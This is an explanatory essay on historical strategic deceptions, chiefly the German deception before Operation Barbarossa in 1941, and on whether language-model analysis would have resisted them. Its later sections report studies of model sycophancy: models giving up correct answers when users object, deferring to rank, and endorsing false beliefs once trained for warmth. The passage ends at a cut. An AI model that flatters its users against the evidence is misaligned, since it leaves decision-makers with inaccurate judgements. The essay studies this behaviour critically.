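# Historical strategic deceptions and whether AI-assisted analysis would have resisted them

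## What strategic deception is and how language models reach a judgement

Strategic deception is the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to a state's leaders or commanders to gain an advantage in a war or campaign. Chinese military doctrine prized it by the fourth century BC, and both sides in the Second World War used it to cover some of their largest operations. The American researcher Barton Whaley collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) reports that some more or less specific warning was present in every one of these cases, yet deception worked in 91% of the cases in which it was tried.

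If the warnings were there, much of the fault lay in how people read them. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It can process in minutes a file that would take an analyst weeks. Given the same papers, would it have reached a better conclusion than the Soviet leadership did in June 1941 or Israeli military intelligence did in October 1973?

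No one can rerun 1941 with a different adviser, so whether AI-assisted analysis would have resisted these deceptions has to be inferred. The best available answer combines the documented record of what each victim knew with measurements of how present models behave.

An intelligence service may obtain the enemy's actual plan and still not believe it. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the other side before an attack. Five were fabrications and five were genuine leaks. Heuer reports that the victims accepted all five fabrications and rejected four of the genuine plans. Ten cases are a small sample, but the victims misjudged nine of them despite holding the kind of evidence that intelligence services most want.

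### The aims and forms of deception

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, distinguish three aims in any deception. The immediate aim is to shape the target's beliefs, the intermediate aim is to change the target's actions, and the ultimate aim is for the deceiver to benefit from those actions. Daniel and colleagues would judge a deception by whether it achieves the ultimate aim, though people often call one successful when it has only shaped the target's beliefs.

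A deception can fail at the first step if the target doesn't believe it. In the summer of 1943 the Allies staged Cockade, a pretended invasion of France across the English Channel. German intelligence judged that Britain lacked the resources for a real one. The German air force stayed out of the destructive battles that the planners had hoped to provoke, and German troops kept leaving for the Eastern Front.

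The deceiver sends signals through channels the target watches, such as newspapers, spies, diplomats or radio traffic. On the target's side, collectors pick up the signals, analysts interpret them, and gatekeepers in the agencies and command staffs decide what the leaders will see. A language model would take over some of the work of the analysts and gatekeepers, so it would be among the first things a deception had to get past. As an adviser, it could at best correct a leader's belief, and the leader might still refuse to act on the correction.

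Deceptions come in two forms. *Misleading deception* (M-type in the literature) makes the target confident in one wrong answer. In 1941, for example, Germany passed off its military build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. *Ambiguity-increasing deception* (A-type) leaves the target unsure which of several answers is right. Before landing in Sicily in 1943, the Allies threatened several other places around the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone those invasions.

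The US Army still teaches this distinction in a February 2019 manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. According to the manual, the ambiguity-increasing form is suited to enemy commanders who are indecisive and avoid risk. The misleading form, which the manual calls "ambiguity-decreasing", is meant to make the enemy "especially certain and very wrong" and is suited to strong-minded commanders who accept risk.

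In practice the two forms of deception overlap. A target who does not commit to the wrong answer may still end up confused, which is often enough for the deceiver. Prudent commanders also tend to hold some resources back for other possibilities. Daniel and colleagues therefore treat the two forms as the ends of a scale and expect few cases to lie right at the misleading end.

### Magruder's principle

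Misleading deception usually works by reinforcing what the victim already believes, because it is easier to maintain an opponent's belief than to change it. Deception planners call this rule Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general in the American Civil War.

Heuer's psychological explanation is that people tend to perceive what they expect. They form impressions quickly, give them up slowly, and fit awkward facts into what they already believe. British intelligence once tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, hoping Germany would then trust Britain's other double agents more. However blatantly the agent behaved, the Germans refused to believe that the agent had changed sides.

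Collecting more information and being more suspicious are weaker defences against deception than they seem. In the experiments Heuer reviewed, extra information generally made people more confident in their judgements but not more accurate. Analysts who suspect deception start to discard evidence, and Heuer argues that they will first discard whatever doesn't fit their preconceptions, which in a misleading deception is likely to be the true evidence.

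Under this principle, reversing a target's belief is harder than playing on it, but deceivers have done it. In 1943 the Germans correctly expected the Allies to invade Sicily. In Operation Mincemeat, the British dressed a corpse as a courier and planted false plans on it that pointed to Sardinia. Hitler saw the intelligence report on the documents and altered his orders immediately afterwards. Still, Daniel and colleagues found that many more successful deceptions played on a target's beliefs than reversed them.

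*Deception Maxims* (1980), a CIA-sponsored study, used Whaley's data on 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973 to estimate how often deception achieved surprise when it drew on the enemy's preconceptions. In 110 of 131 cases, the deceivers had based their plan on those preconceptions. Surprise followed in 106 of those 110 cases (96%) and in 17 of the other 21 (81%).

That gap of 15 percentage points depends on only eight failures, four in each group. If two of the four failures among the 21 had been successes, the lower figure would be 90% and the gap would shrink by more than half. The cases are also a convenience sample, because Whaley worked from engagements for which he could find a usable account. Heuer points out that historians pay more attention to deceptions that succeeded than to occasions when nobody deceived anyone.

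When a deceiver reinforces something the target already believes, the target might have gone on believing it without the deception. Daniel and colleagues concede that one cannot know for sure, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Some of the 106 surprises may owe more to the victim's stubbornness than to the deceiver's skill.

The figures are better evidence of how often deceivers in the recorded cases built on the target's existing beliefs. They did so in 84% of the cases in the 1980 study and in 79% of Whaley's earlier set of 68. A human or machine adviser should therefore expect a deception to agree with what the adviser's own side already thinks.

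### Weighing evidence in odds

How far a warning ought to move somebody who thinks an attack unlikely is a question with an exact answer, provided that one can supply the inputs. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the new evidence, written here as odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The *posterior odds* are the odds after considering the evidence, and they become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

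In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article that grew out of research inside the CIA, Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. Suppose an analyst judges the deployment twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If the odds of war were 1 to 10 beforehand (about 9%), they are now 2 to 10 (about 17%). War is still unlikely, but an analyst who writes "war unlikely" both before and after the deployment conceals that the risk has nearly doubled.

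Suppose three more reports arrive, each three times as probable if war is coming as if it is not. If they are independent, the odds of war rise to 54 to 10, or about 84%. If all three come from the same informant, they should count as one report, and the odds are only 6 to 10, or about 38%. *Single-source dependence* occurs when a conclusion seems to rest on many independent reports but rests on a single source. A deceiver who controls several channels can create it deliberately.

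A cover story works by bringing the likelihood ratio close to 1. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the frontier. The analyst may already have decided that, if the big power does not mean to invade, it must at least mean to apply heavy pressure. Troop movements are then almost as probable without an invasion as with one, so an analyst who does the arithmetic correctly will leave the odds about where they were. Further warnings of the same kind will not change the odds either.

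The prior can also affect a judgement twice, first as the starting point and again through the weight given to new evidence. Zlotnick observes that analysts' opinions about what is going on influence their opinions about which reports are accurate. Someone who finds an attack absurd will tend to distrust a source who reports one, and so give little weight to evidence that might have changed the prior.

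People also revise their estimates less than their own reading of the evidence implies. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which volunteers read a scenario of international events and gave a likelihood ratio for each new development. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically put the overall odds at 2 to 1. A machine that multiplied the ratios would correct this error, but it would not correct ratios that a cover story had already distorted.

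Giving more weight to signs of attack can also cause false alarms. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks and found that specific signs of attack were present each time, but officials discounted them because they clashed with long-standing assumptions. He proposed giving such signs more weight. Heuer objects that Ben-Zvi left out cases in which analysts rightly dismissed alarming signs as manoeuvres or bluff. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack, but the visit was genuine. Anyone who claims that an AI system would have caught a past surprise attack should also explain what warnings the same system would have produced in years when no attack came.

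### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model reaches a judgement by producing text one small piece at a time, normally without working through Bayes' rule. The judgement depends on the model's training and on the material the user provides.

Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers collect an enormous body of text, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. The model picks up facts about armies or treaties because they help it predict the text, without anyone entering them individually.

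In Bayesian terms, pretraining supplies much of a model's prior. This could help an analyst, since a model draws on far more military history, including earlier deceptions, than any one desk officer has read, and it has no career in the ministry whose assumptions are in question. The prior could also do harm, because a model trained on the published opinion of a period will probably lean towards that opinion, which a good deceiver exploits. In 1941 many well-informed observers around the world expected Hitler to present demands before any attack on the Soviet Union, and a model trained on their writings would very likely have predicted the same. Present models are biased towards what actually happened in 1941, because their training text includes the outcome. Researchers who test models on past events call this *hindsight leakage*.

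A freshly pretrained model, or base model, continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the training stages that usually follow. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people, or models standing in for them, compare possible answers, and the training rewards the answers they rate highly. Some developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can verify, as in mathematics, but no program can verify a judgement about whether an attack is coming before it happens. These later stages now account for a growing share of improvements in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific review.

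These later stages make a model useful to an analyst. On request, it will list rival explanations and go through the evidence against each, which is close to the remedy Heuer recommends. He cites research in which people were poor at thinking up a full set of hypotheses. The danger is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user's stated or inferred view against the evidence. Researchers have commonly blamed preference tuning, reasonably, since people like answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues traced the tendency through the training of three small open models and found most of it in place before preference tuning began, so fixing only that stage would probably leave much of it behind.

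Sycophancy matters here because of Magruder's principle. If the deceiver's story is usually what the leader already believes, a model that agrees with the leader also supports that story, even if the deceiver never tampered with the model or knew it existed.

Neither kind of training includes this morning's cables. The model receives those as *supplied documents*. Either the user puts them in the prompt with the question, or a search program selects passages from an archive and inserts them. Supplied documents don't change the model's parameters and affect only the current answer.

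Before the 1973 war, according to Heuer, American analysts hastily compared each day's report with the previous day's and never systematically considered the accumulated evidence. A language model's plainest advantage is that it can read a large file all at once, and do so afresh the next day, with no published estimate of its own to defend. But the deceiver has written part of that file. According to Daniel and colleagues, a deceiver's signal can fail because the channel garbles it, or because the target misreads it, dismisses it or never receives it. A model that overlooked nothing would catch some neglected warnings, but it would pick up the planted signals just as reliably.

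Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how a claim in the prompt affects a model's answers. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of small open models, with and without a sentence asserting that a particular option was correct, and recorded how far the odds of that option moved. This shift is in effect the likelihood ratio that the model gave to the assertion. Even in the base models, the odds moved more when the assertion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable speaker. Intelligence services similarly grade informants by reliability, which is why deceivers go to great trouble to speak through a source the target trusts.

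Yao and colleagues found that a second behaviour, abandoning a stated answer because the user objects, has a different origin. It was largely absent in base models but appeared in every version with later training. A planted report and pressure from an impatient minister therefore seem to affect a model in separate ways, and training it to resist the minister's pressure may do little to protect it from the report. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters and were answering test questions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a leading system reading intelligence files.

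Somebody also has to choose the documents the model reads. Heuer describes an experiment in which experts who received an incomplete diagram of the ways a system could fail did not notice what was missing. A model may do better if its user asks what evidence is absent, but it cannot read a report that an official has held back. If officials have removed whatever contradicts the leader, the deceiver's story may best explain the remaining documents, and a careful reading of them will then lead to the wrong answer.

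## Germany's attack on the Soviet Union, June 1941

At first light on 22 June 1941, German troops crossed the Soviet border in Operation Barbarossa. Moscow did not order a counterattack until several hours after sunrise. By then, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history, the Germans had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks.

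The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and the Soviet Union was still supplying Germany with raw materials when the attack came. Yet Stalin had received many warnings. Steury (2006), in a review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, cites a count of 87 separate, credible ones during 1940 and 1941. They were hard to judge, though, because many gave wrong dates or came from governments that stood to gain from a Soviet-German war, and Germany was spreading a plausible explanation for everything it could not hide.

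### What Moscow knew

Of all the evidence, the German troops on the border were the hardest for Stalin to dismiss. *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds* (Hill, 2010) reports that on 5 May Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, estimated that 103 to 107 divisions faced the Soviet Union and expected more. By late June his estimate had risen to between 120 and 122, according to an account on the history website Weapons and Warfare, but he placed slightly more, 122 to 126, opposite Britain. About 200 divisions were actually ready to invade the Soviet Union, 154 of them German. By Golikov's June figures, Germany had split its army almost evenly between two enemies, which fit Stalin's belief that Germany would deal with Britain first.

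The best early warning came on 29 December 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the plan for Barbarossa, when the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March 1941. Meltyukhov's *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (*Stalin's Missed Chance*) calls this a major success but shows that the reporting had serious flaws. The source had not seen the order. A follow-up on 4 January said that Germany expected to bring Britain to its knees first, an assumption that would later mislead Stalin. Hitler's directive called for defeating the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended.

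The two most valuable agents in Berlin worked for the NKGB, the state security service. They were code-named Starshina, who was at the headquarters of the German air force, and Korsikanets, who was in the economics ministry. By the end of April both had reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack, but neither could give a date. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo who posed as a German journalist, is better known, but Hill rates his reports before May as less useful. Sorge depended on what the German ambassador and military attaché told him, and Meltyukhov argues that he unwittingly passed on German disinformation. In a telegram he wrote on 20 June, Sorge reported the ambassador's view that war was inevitable, but he also gave no date.

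A warning from Prague was much closer to the actual date. On 17 April a Soviet intelligence officer there reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR* says that his source, a German officer working under cover as chief engineer at the Skoda plants, already had Moscow's full trust. Stalin returned the report with a note in red pencil: "English provocation. Sort it out!"

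On 3 April 1941 Churchill sent Stalin a genuine warning through the British ambassador. The message, based on decrypted German signals, described German armoured divisions moving between Romania and southern Poland as events in Yugoslavia changed, and it reached Stalin just over a fortnight later. But Churchill had been trying to alarm Stalin about Hitler since May 1940, when, according to War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake*, Britain had no evidence of a planned invasion. Since Churchill might have warned Stalin whether or not Germany planned to invade, a British warning had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Steury also concedes that Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt.

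In June the signs became more specific:

- On 4 June the Soviet envoy in Hungary reported a conversation with a Slovak diplomat about German preparations to attack, according to documents listed by the Presidential Library in *June (before June 22)*.
- On 20 June a telegram from Sofia gave 21 or 22 June as the possible date of a clash, as the Presidential Library also records.
- That same day the head of the port of Riga telephoned to say that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave without finishing their loading or unloading.
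- On the evening of 21 June a Soviet spy inside the German embassy in Moscow reported that everyone there expected war that night, and a German deserter crossed the border with the same news.

By then, however, at least fourteen specific dates reported for the attack had passed, from March to mid-June. Some of those reports may have been accurate when agents sent them. Hitler's directive set 15 May for the completion of preparations, so a spy who had read it would have reported a date that turned out to be wrong.

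### How the German deception worked

Germany could not hide three million men near the Soviet border, so it gave false reasons for their presence, including the war with Britain. Murphy's book reprints two letters, supposedly from Hitler to Stalin, saying that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading the British Isles. Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss but accepts that others may doubt them. The story depended on Stalin's conviction that Hitler would deal with Britain first. Stalin assumed that Hitler had learned from the First World War, which Germany lost fighting on two fronts.

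The Germans kept up the pretence inside their own army. WW2 Today's *'Exercises' on the Russian border* quotes Siegfried Knappe, an artillery officer on the frontier. Two days before the invasion, Knappe's superior told the officers to choose gun positions "in the event of an attack on Russia", and they stared at him in disbelief. A Soviet informant among these officers would have passed on sincere denials that an attack was coming.

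The other story was that Germany was massing troops to blackmail the Soviets into concessions, which could explain a build-up of any size. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told British contacts known to be indiscreet that he had drawn up a list of demands for the Soviets. Propaganda officials spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Stalin knew that Germany was short of supplies, and thought an invasion would jeopardise the deliveries it was already getting from the Soviet Union. He had also used demands this way himself in 1939, when he presented them to Finland before attacking it.

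If Germany had to make demands before attacking, Stalin still had time as long as none had arrived. Barton Whaley called this the "ultimatum stratagem", and Daniel and colleagues quote his conclusion that it left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". They treat Barbarossa as an unusually strong example of misleading deception.

The story that Germany was threatening war only to win concessions also explained away most of the warnings. A state seeking concessions would mass troops, send reconnaissance aircraft over the border and let its victim hear rumours of war, just as a state preparing to invade might.

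Stalin also suspected that German generals wanted war and would use any incident to force Hitler into it. Soviet aircraft therefore had orders to stay at least six miles from the border, and troops were not allowed to take up combat positions. According to Meltyukhov, Soviet intelligence told Berlin a similar story about its own side, that aggressive Soviet generals were pressing a peaceable Stalin, so Stalin evidently found the idea plausible enough to use on Hitler.

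In the last week before the attack, the Germans needed only to avoid talking with Soviet officials. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked to visit Berlin, and the Germans put him off. When the Soviet ambassador, Vladimir Dekanozov, called at the German foreign ministry on 18 June, the official who received him had laid out a map of the Near East, as if Germany were focused on the British there. On 21 June Dekanozov had orders to hand a protest to the German foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who had deliberately left Berlin.

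### How a warning reached Stalin

At least five Soviet agencies collected foreign intelligence. The NKGB's foreign intelligence directorate, under Pavel Fitin, sent its material on Germany to Golikov's military intelligence and its most important reports to Stalin, Molotov and Marshal Voroshilov. Molotov later recalled spending half of each day reading intelligence reports. Meltyukhov blames weak analytical staffs in Moscow for letting German disinformation reach the Kremlin.

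Golikov's summary of 20 March 1941 shows how an analyst could distort evidence before passing it on. According to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy*, Soviet reporting that month described three versions of a German attack plan, one of them correct, and Golikov's report contained a fourth that was pure fantasy. Golikov concluded that rumours and documents about an inevitable war that spring were disinformation from British and German intelligence.

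The forecast was nearly right, since Germany did not attack until the summer solstice. But Golikov did harm by calling the reports enemy fabrications when he could have called them uncertain about timing. This gave readers a reason to discount the same sources when they reported again in June. His tone had changed by 5 May, when he warned that the German concentration would grow, but Soviet leaders were already using the label of disinformation.

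Golikov had reason to be careful, because Stalin had purged his own intelligence services in the late 1930s. In his memoir *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, written in 1970, Fitin (2015) recalls that Moscow called home almost all its chief intelligence officers abroad in 1938 and 1939, and that many of them fell victim to the repression. Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's predecessor, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, lost the post in 1940 and was shot in October 1941. Murphy, according to Steury's summary of his book, accuses Golikov of suppressing or altering reports that contradicted Stalin, and Golikov prospered. In March 1941 Golikov could not have foreseen Proskurov's execution, but he knew about the purges and Proskurov's removal.

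Some warnings got through intact. On 16 June the NKGB's Berlin station sent an urgent message from Starshina that Germany was about to attack. Fitin remembered it as naming 22 June, but the Weapons and Warfare account lists a 16 June report that put the attack between 22 and 25 June. If this was the same message, Fitin remembered it as more exact than it was.

Stalin summoned Fitin and the head of the NKGB, Vsevolod Merkulov, for one o'clock the next day. By Fitin's account, Stalin kept them standing and asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that the source was a German who shared their political ideas, worked in the air ministry and was well informed, and that there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause, Stalin said "Disinformation!" and dismissed them. Stalin wrote on the report that Starshina was "not a 'source', but a disinformer".

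Fitin was badly shaken. He and Merkulov immediately cabled Berlin to have the message checked, but had received no answer when the invasion began. Fitin had vouched for a named agent with direct access, as a sceptical reader would demand. This made no difference, because Stalin objected that the agent might be working for the Germans, and a double agent in the German air ministry would look much the same as a genuine one.

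### Why Stalin did not believe it

Whaley attributes Stalin's surprise to German deception, and the best evidence for this comes from London. British officials also believed that Hitler would issue an ultimatum, and many still believed it after reading German war orders in decrypted signals. They had better evidence than Moscow, no reason to fear Stalin, and strong reasons to hope that Hitler would turn east, so their acceptance of the ultimatum theory suggests that it was convincing. Deception does not fully explain Stalin's surprise, though, because he had his own reasons to think an invasion irrational and might have reached the same conclusion without it.

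Murphy blames Stalin and the fear that surrounded him. Steury agrees that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was to blame for ignoring them, but thinks Murphy is too ready to count every German movement as a warning. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, recalled that openly contradicting Stalin could mean being taken "to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. As late as 21 June, Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London, reported that he still considered an attack unlikely, although he had British intelligence on the German concentrations. But fear explains the conduct of Golikov and Maisky better than it explains Stalin's, and Fitin told Stalin the truth even though he was frightened too.

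Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* presents a more reasonable Stalin. According to Haslam's summary of the argument in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* (2000), Stalin reasoned that Hitler would not make the fatal mistake of fighting a war on two fronts, and trusted this reasoning over reports from agents in the field. Stalin was also preoccupied with the danger from Britain. Gorodetsky nonetheless calls the policy "rational and level-headed".

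Haslam replies that no level-headed ruler would have destroyed most of the officer corps while Hitler was rearming, or executed so many intelligence officers that Moscow had no contact with its London agents throughout 1940. That is a fair criticism of Stalin as a ruler, but it does not show that this deduction was unreasonable. Britain did want the Soviet Union in the war, and Hill also accepts that a two-front war was folly for Germany. Stalin's mistake was *mirror-imaging*, assuming that an adversary weighs costs and benefits as the analyst would. Hitler wanted an empire in the east for ideological reasons and expected a quick victory.

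Most historians reject Meltyukhov's claim that Stalin was preparing his own attack for the summer of 1941. The general staff did draft a pre-emptive strike in May, but according to Zhukov's later testimony, Stalin sharply rejected the idea. In *Советские планы ответа на военные приготовления Германии*, Myakota and Kudryashov (2025) examine that spring's planning documents and conclude that these documents were working drafts and that the military leadership had no plan to attack Germany.

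Whaley and Gorodetsky explain Stalin's belief well up to about mid-June, but they are less convincing on the final week, when the expected demands had not come and Germany refused even to talk. Reasoned suspicion should have weakened by then, but Stalin doubted only the bad news. He treated the deserter of 21 June as a possible plant by German generals while still waiting for an ultimatum. Murphy's emphasis on self-deception fits this week better, and so does his subordinates' fear, since those who might have pressed Stalin had learned not to challenge him.

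### What a machine summary could have changed

Nobody can give a language model the complete Soviet file. Meltyukhov points out that editors have mostly published the reports that later events confirmed, so a model that read the printed collections would get a clearer picture than Stalin had. It would also know about Barbarossa from its training. The analysis below is therefore inference about a model that had the whole file, including the misleading reports, and did not know the outcome.

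Such a model could sort the file well. It could trace each report to its origin, marking Sorge's telegrams as embassy opinion and checking whether Starshina and Korsikanets had independent access to what they both reported. It could also compare reports held by different agencies. Churchill's message, for instance, described armoured divisions leaving for Poland and then turning back because of Yugoslavia. This may explain why the spring dates had passed, but Stalin had dismissed the message as British meddling.

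A model could also have corrected the lesson people drew from the missed dates. The quiet weeks were a reason to think an attack in 1941 less likely, but not to think one less likely in the next few days. Suppose an analyst in mid-May gives a 50% chance of an attack within ten weeks, or 5% for each week. After five quiet weeks, the chance that an attack is still coming has fallen to about 33%, but the chance of one in the coming week has risen to nearly 7%, because fewer weeks remain.

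A direct comparison of invasion and blackmail would have been more important. Most of the file fitted both explanations, but the events of the final week fitted invasion better. A blackmailer has to state his demands at some point, and should welcome an approach from a worried victim. Germany gave no substantive reply to the Soviet approaches, and its ships left Riga with their cargo unfinished. Suppose the odds of invasion against blackmail were 1 to 4 in mid-June, and that the silence was twice as probable, and the ships' departure three times as probable, if Germany meant to invade. The odds would then be 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of invasion. These figures are invented, and a determined sceptic could call the ships' departure part of the pressure, but the calculation shows how a reader who believed in blackmail could have had good reason to change their mind within a week.

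Before June a model would probably have done no better than the British, and would have rated blackmail the more likely explanation. It might well have supported the inference from Hitler's past methods, though a few precedents are weak evidence for a rule. By the evening of 21 June it should have rated an attack within days as at least an even chance. This is a modest improvement, and it depends on someone asking the model to compare the explanations. Golikov's staff would have chosen the documents and written the question, and models' answers tend to match their users' views.

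Stalin would also have had to believe the analysis. He had already seen the main warnings. He had read Starshina's report, questioned Fitin about the source and decided that the source was lying. A better summary of the same reports would still have come from intelligence services he thought the enemy had penetrated. A higher estimate of the risk of invasion would not have settled what to do, either. Molotov argued long afterwards that acting on the warnings would have given Hitler an excuse to attack sooner. Anyone who believed that could accept a 60% risk of invasion and still refuse to mobilize.

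The more promising readers were Zhukov and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar. Both could see that Germany was poised to attack, but when Stalin insisted otherwise they assumed he knew something they did not. A summary of every agency's files could have shown them that no agency had evidence to justify his confidence, although it would have missed Hitler's letters if they were genuine and Stalin had kept them to himself. The two men might then have pressed earlier for the border alert they proposed on the evening of 21 June, a smaller step than the general mobilization Stalin equated with war. Hill judges that if the army had been deployed defensively, with even part of it ready, far more Soviet troops would probably have been able to wear down the invaders. A few days' notice would have been too short for that deployment, but it could have got soldiers out of their barracks.

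## Whether a language model would have contradicted the leader

Filipp Golikov, who summarized the warnings of 1941 for Stalin, had good reason to fear him. A language model given the same reports would have had no post to lose. But language models are trained partly to give answers that people like, so it might have leaned towards Stalin's view without any threat.

Golikov deferred to Stalin's opinions out of fear, whereas training gives a language model a tendency to agree with whoever is asking. The same model might therefore have supported Stalin when his staff used it and supported Pavel Fitin, who believed the warnings, when Fitin used it.

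### How approval becomes a tendency to agree

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the tendency from the people who rate answers to the finished model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference tuning. It has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A program learns to give each answer a score, called the reward, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other.
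3. Further training makes high-scoring answers more frequent, while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point.

Their result for the last step can take the same odds form as Bayes' rule:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

A slight preference among raters can become a model's usual behaviour. Training weights each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model starts by endorsing a user's false claim one time in five (odds of 1 to 4), and raters prefer the endorsement to the correction in 60% of comparisons (3 to 2). If β is 1, the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, and the model endorses the claim 27% of the time. If β is 5, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the model endorses the claim about two times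 in three. These figures are invented, and they assume that all agreeing answers earn the same reward.

Training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses a claim. But the theory that Germany was only blackmailing the Soviet Union was plausible enough that almost any model would sometimes have supported it, so training could have amplified that support.

Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that training then shifted models accordingly. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. That would leave whatever deference the model had before preference tuning.

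The deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models in their October 2026 study survives later training. Most of the finished models gave a user's claim at least as much weight as the base models did. The finished models still changed their answers less often, because the training also made them favour their own answers roughly two to twenty times as strongly. A model that rarely changes its answers also keeps wrong ones, so a low rate of changed answers doesn't prove good judgement.

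In conversation, however, the finished models gave up more than half of their weakly held correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones, depending on the model. When the user named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, models with later training switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. The same sentence swayed them in only 12% to 52% of cases when it came before the question.

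Preference tuning does not explain all of this. In one family of models, the version with only instruction tuning gave in most often, and preference tuning reduced the problem. In another family, the problem grew at every stage of training.

### Why users keep agreeable models

Users' preferences could also keep sycophantic models in service. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful conduct. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

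The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. Affirming replies raised participants' ratings of how right they were by roughly 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. Participants also became less willing to apologize or make amends, but they trusted the agreeable models more and were more inclined to use them again.

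According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the agreeable and less agreeable models as equally objective. In one experiment, the effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was more objective. A leader might discount praise from a frightened officer but accept it from a machine that seems to have no stake in the matter.

A friendly manner can also make a model more likely to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on real conversations in which the models' replies had been rewritten in a warmer style (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026). The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average, and 11 points higher when users stated a false belief. The warm models were also about 40% more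 likely to affirm such beliefs.

As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a curt, neutral style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth probably caused the damage. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score. A ministry that chose a model by these scores could miss the problem.

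### How models respond to rank

A staff officer would probably have written Stalin's prompts and attributed his views to the General Secretary, and this wording may affect how much a model defers. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed medical opinions to people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician, and found that models deferred more as the rank rose. An earlier study had found almost no effect when users claimed expertise for themselves. Joswin and colleagues suggest that models may discount such claims because any user can make them.

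The evidence on whether a model would have contradicted the leader is mixed. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a user who insisted on an answer generally swayed the models more than a professor did. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave way more often when they had reason to think the user was an expert. A leader's view would probably carry extra weight whether it came as insistence or as expert opinion, but nobody has measured how much weight models give to a head of government's view.

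Repetition by others adds to the effect. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports tests of five small open models with wrong claims from one or several authorities. Even the most resistant model deferred in 61% to 62% of cases when several authorities agreed, up from 34% to 46% with one. By June 1941, Golikov's reports and the letters of Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London, contained views close to Stalin's, partly because both men knew what he thought. A model that counted them as separate authorities would have been relying on a single source, Stalin.

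### When agreement is reasonable

An adviser who changes an estimate after hearing the leader's opinion may be learning from it rather than flattering the leader. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prompt stating the user's view may contain valid evidence, so a model that moves towards that view may be updating rationally. Stalin saw reports from every agency and might have had private messages from Hitler. Zhukov and Timoshenko inferred that he knew something they did not, and a model could have made the same inference.

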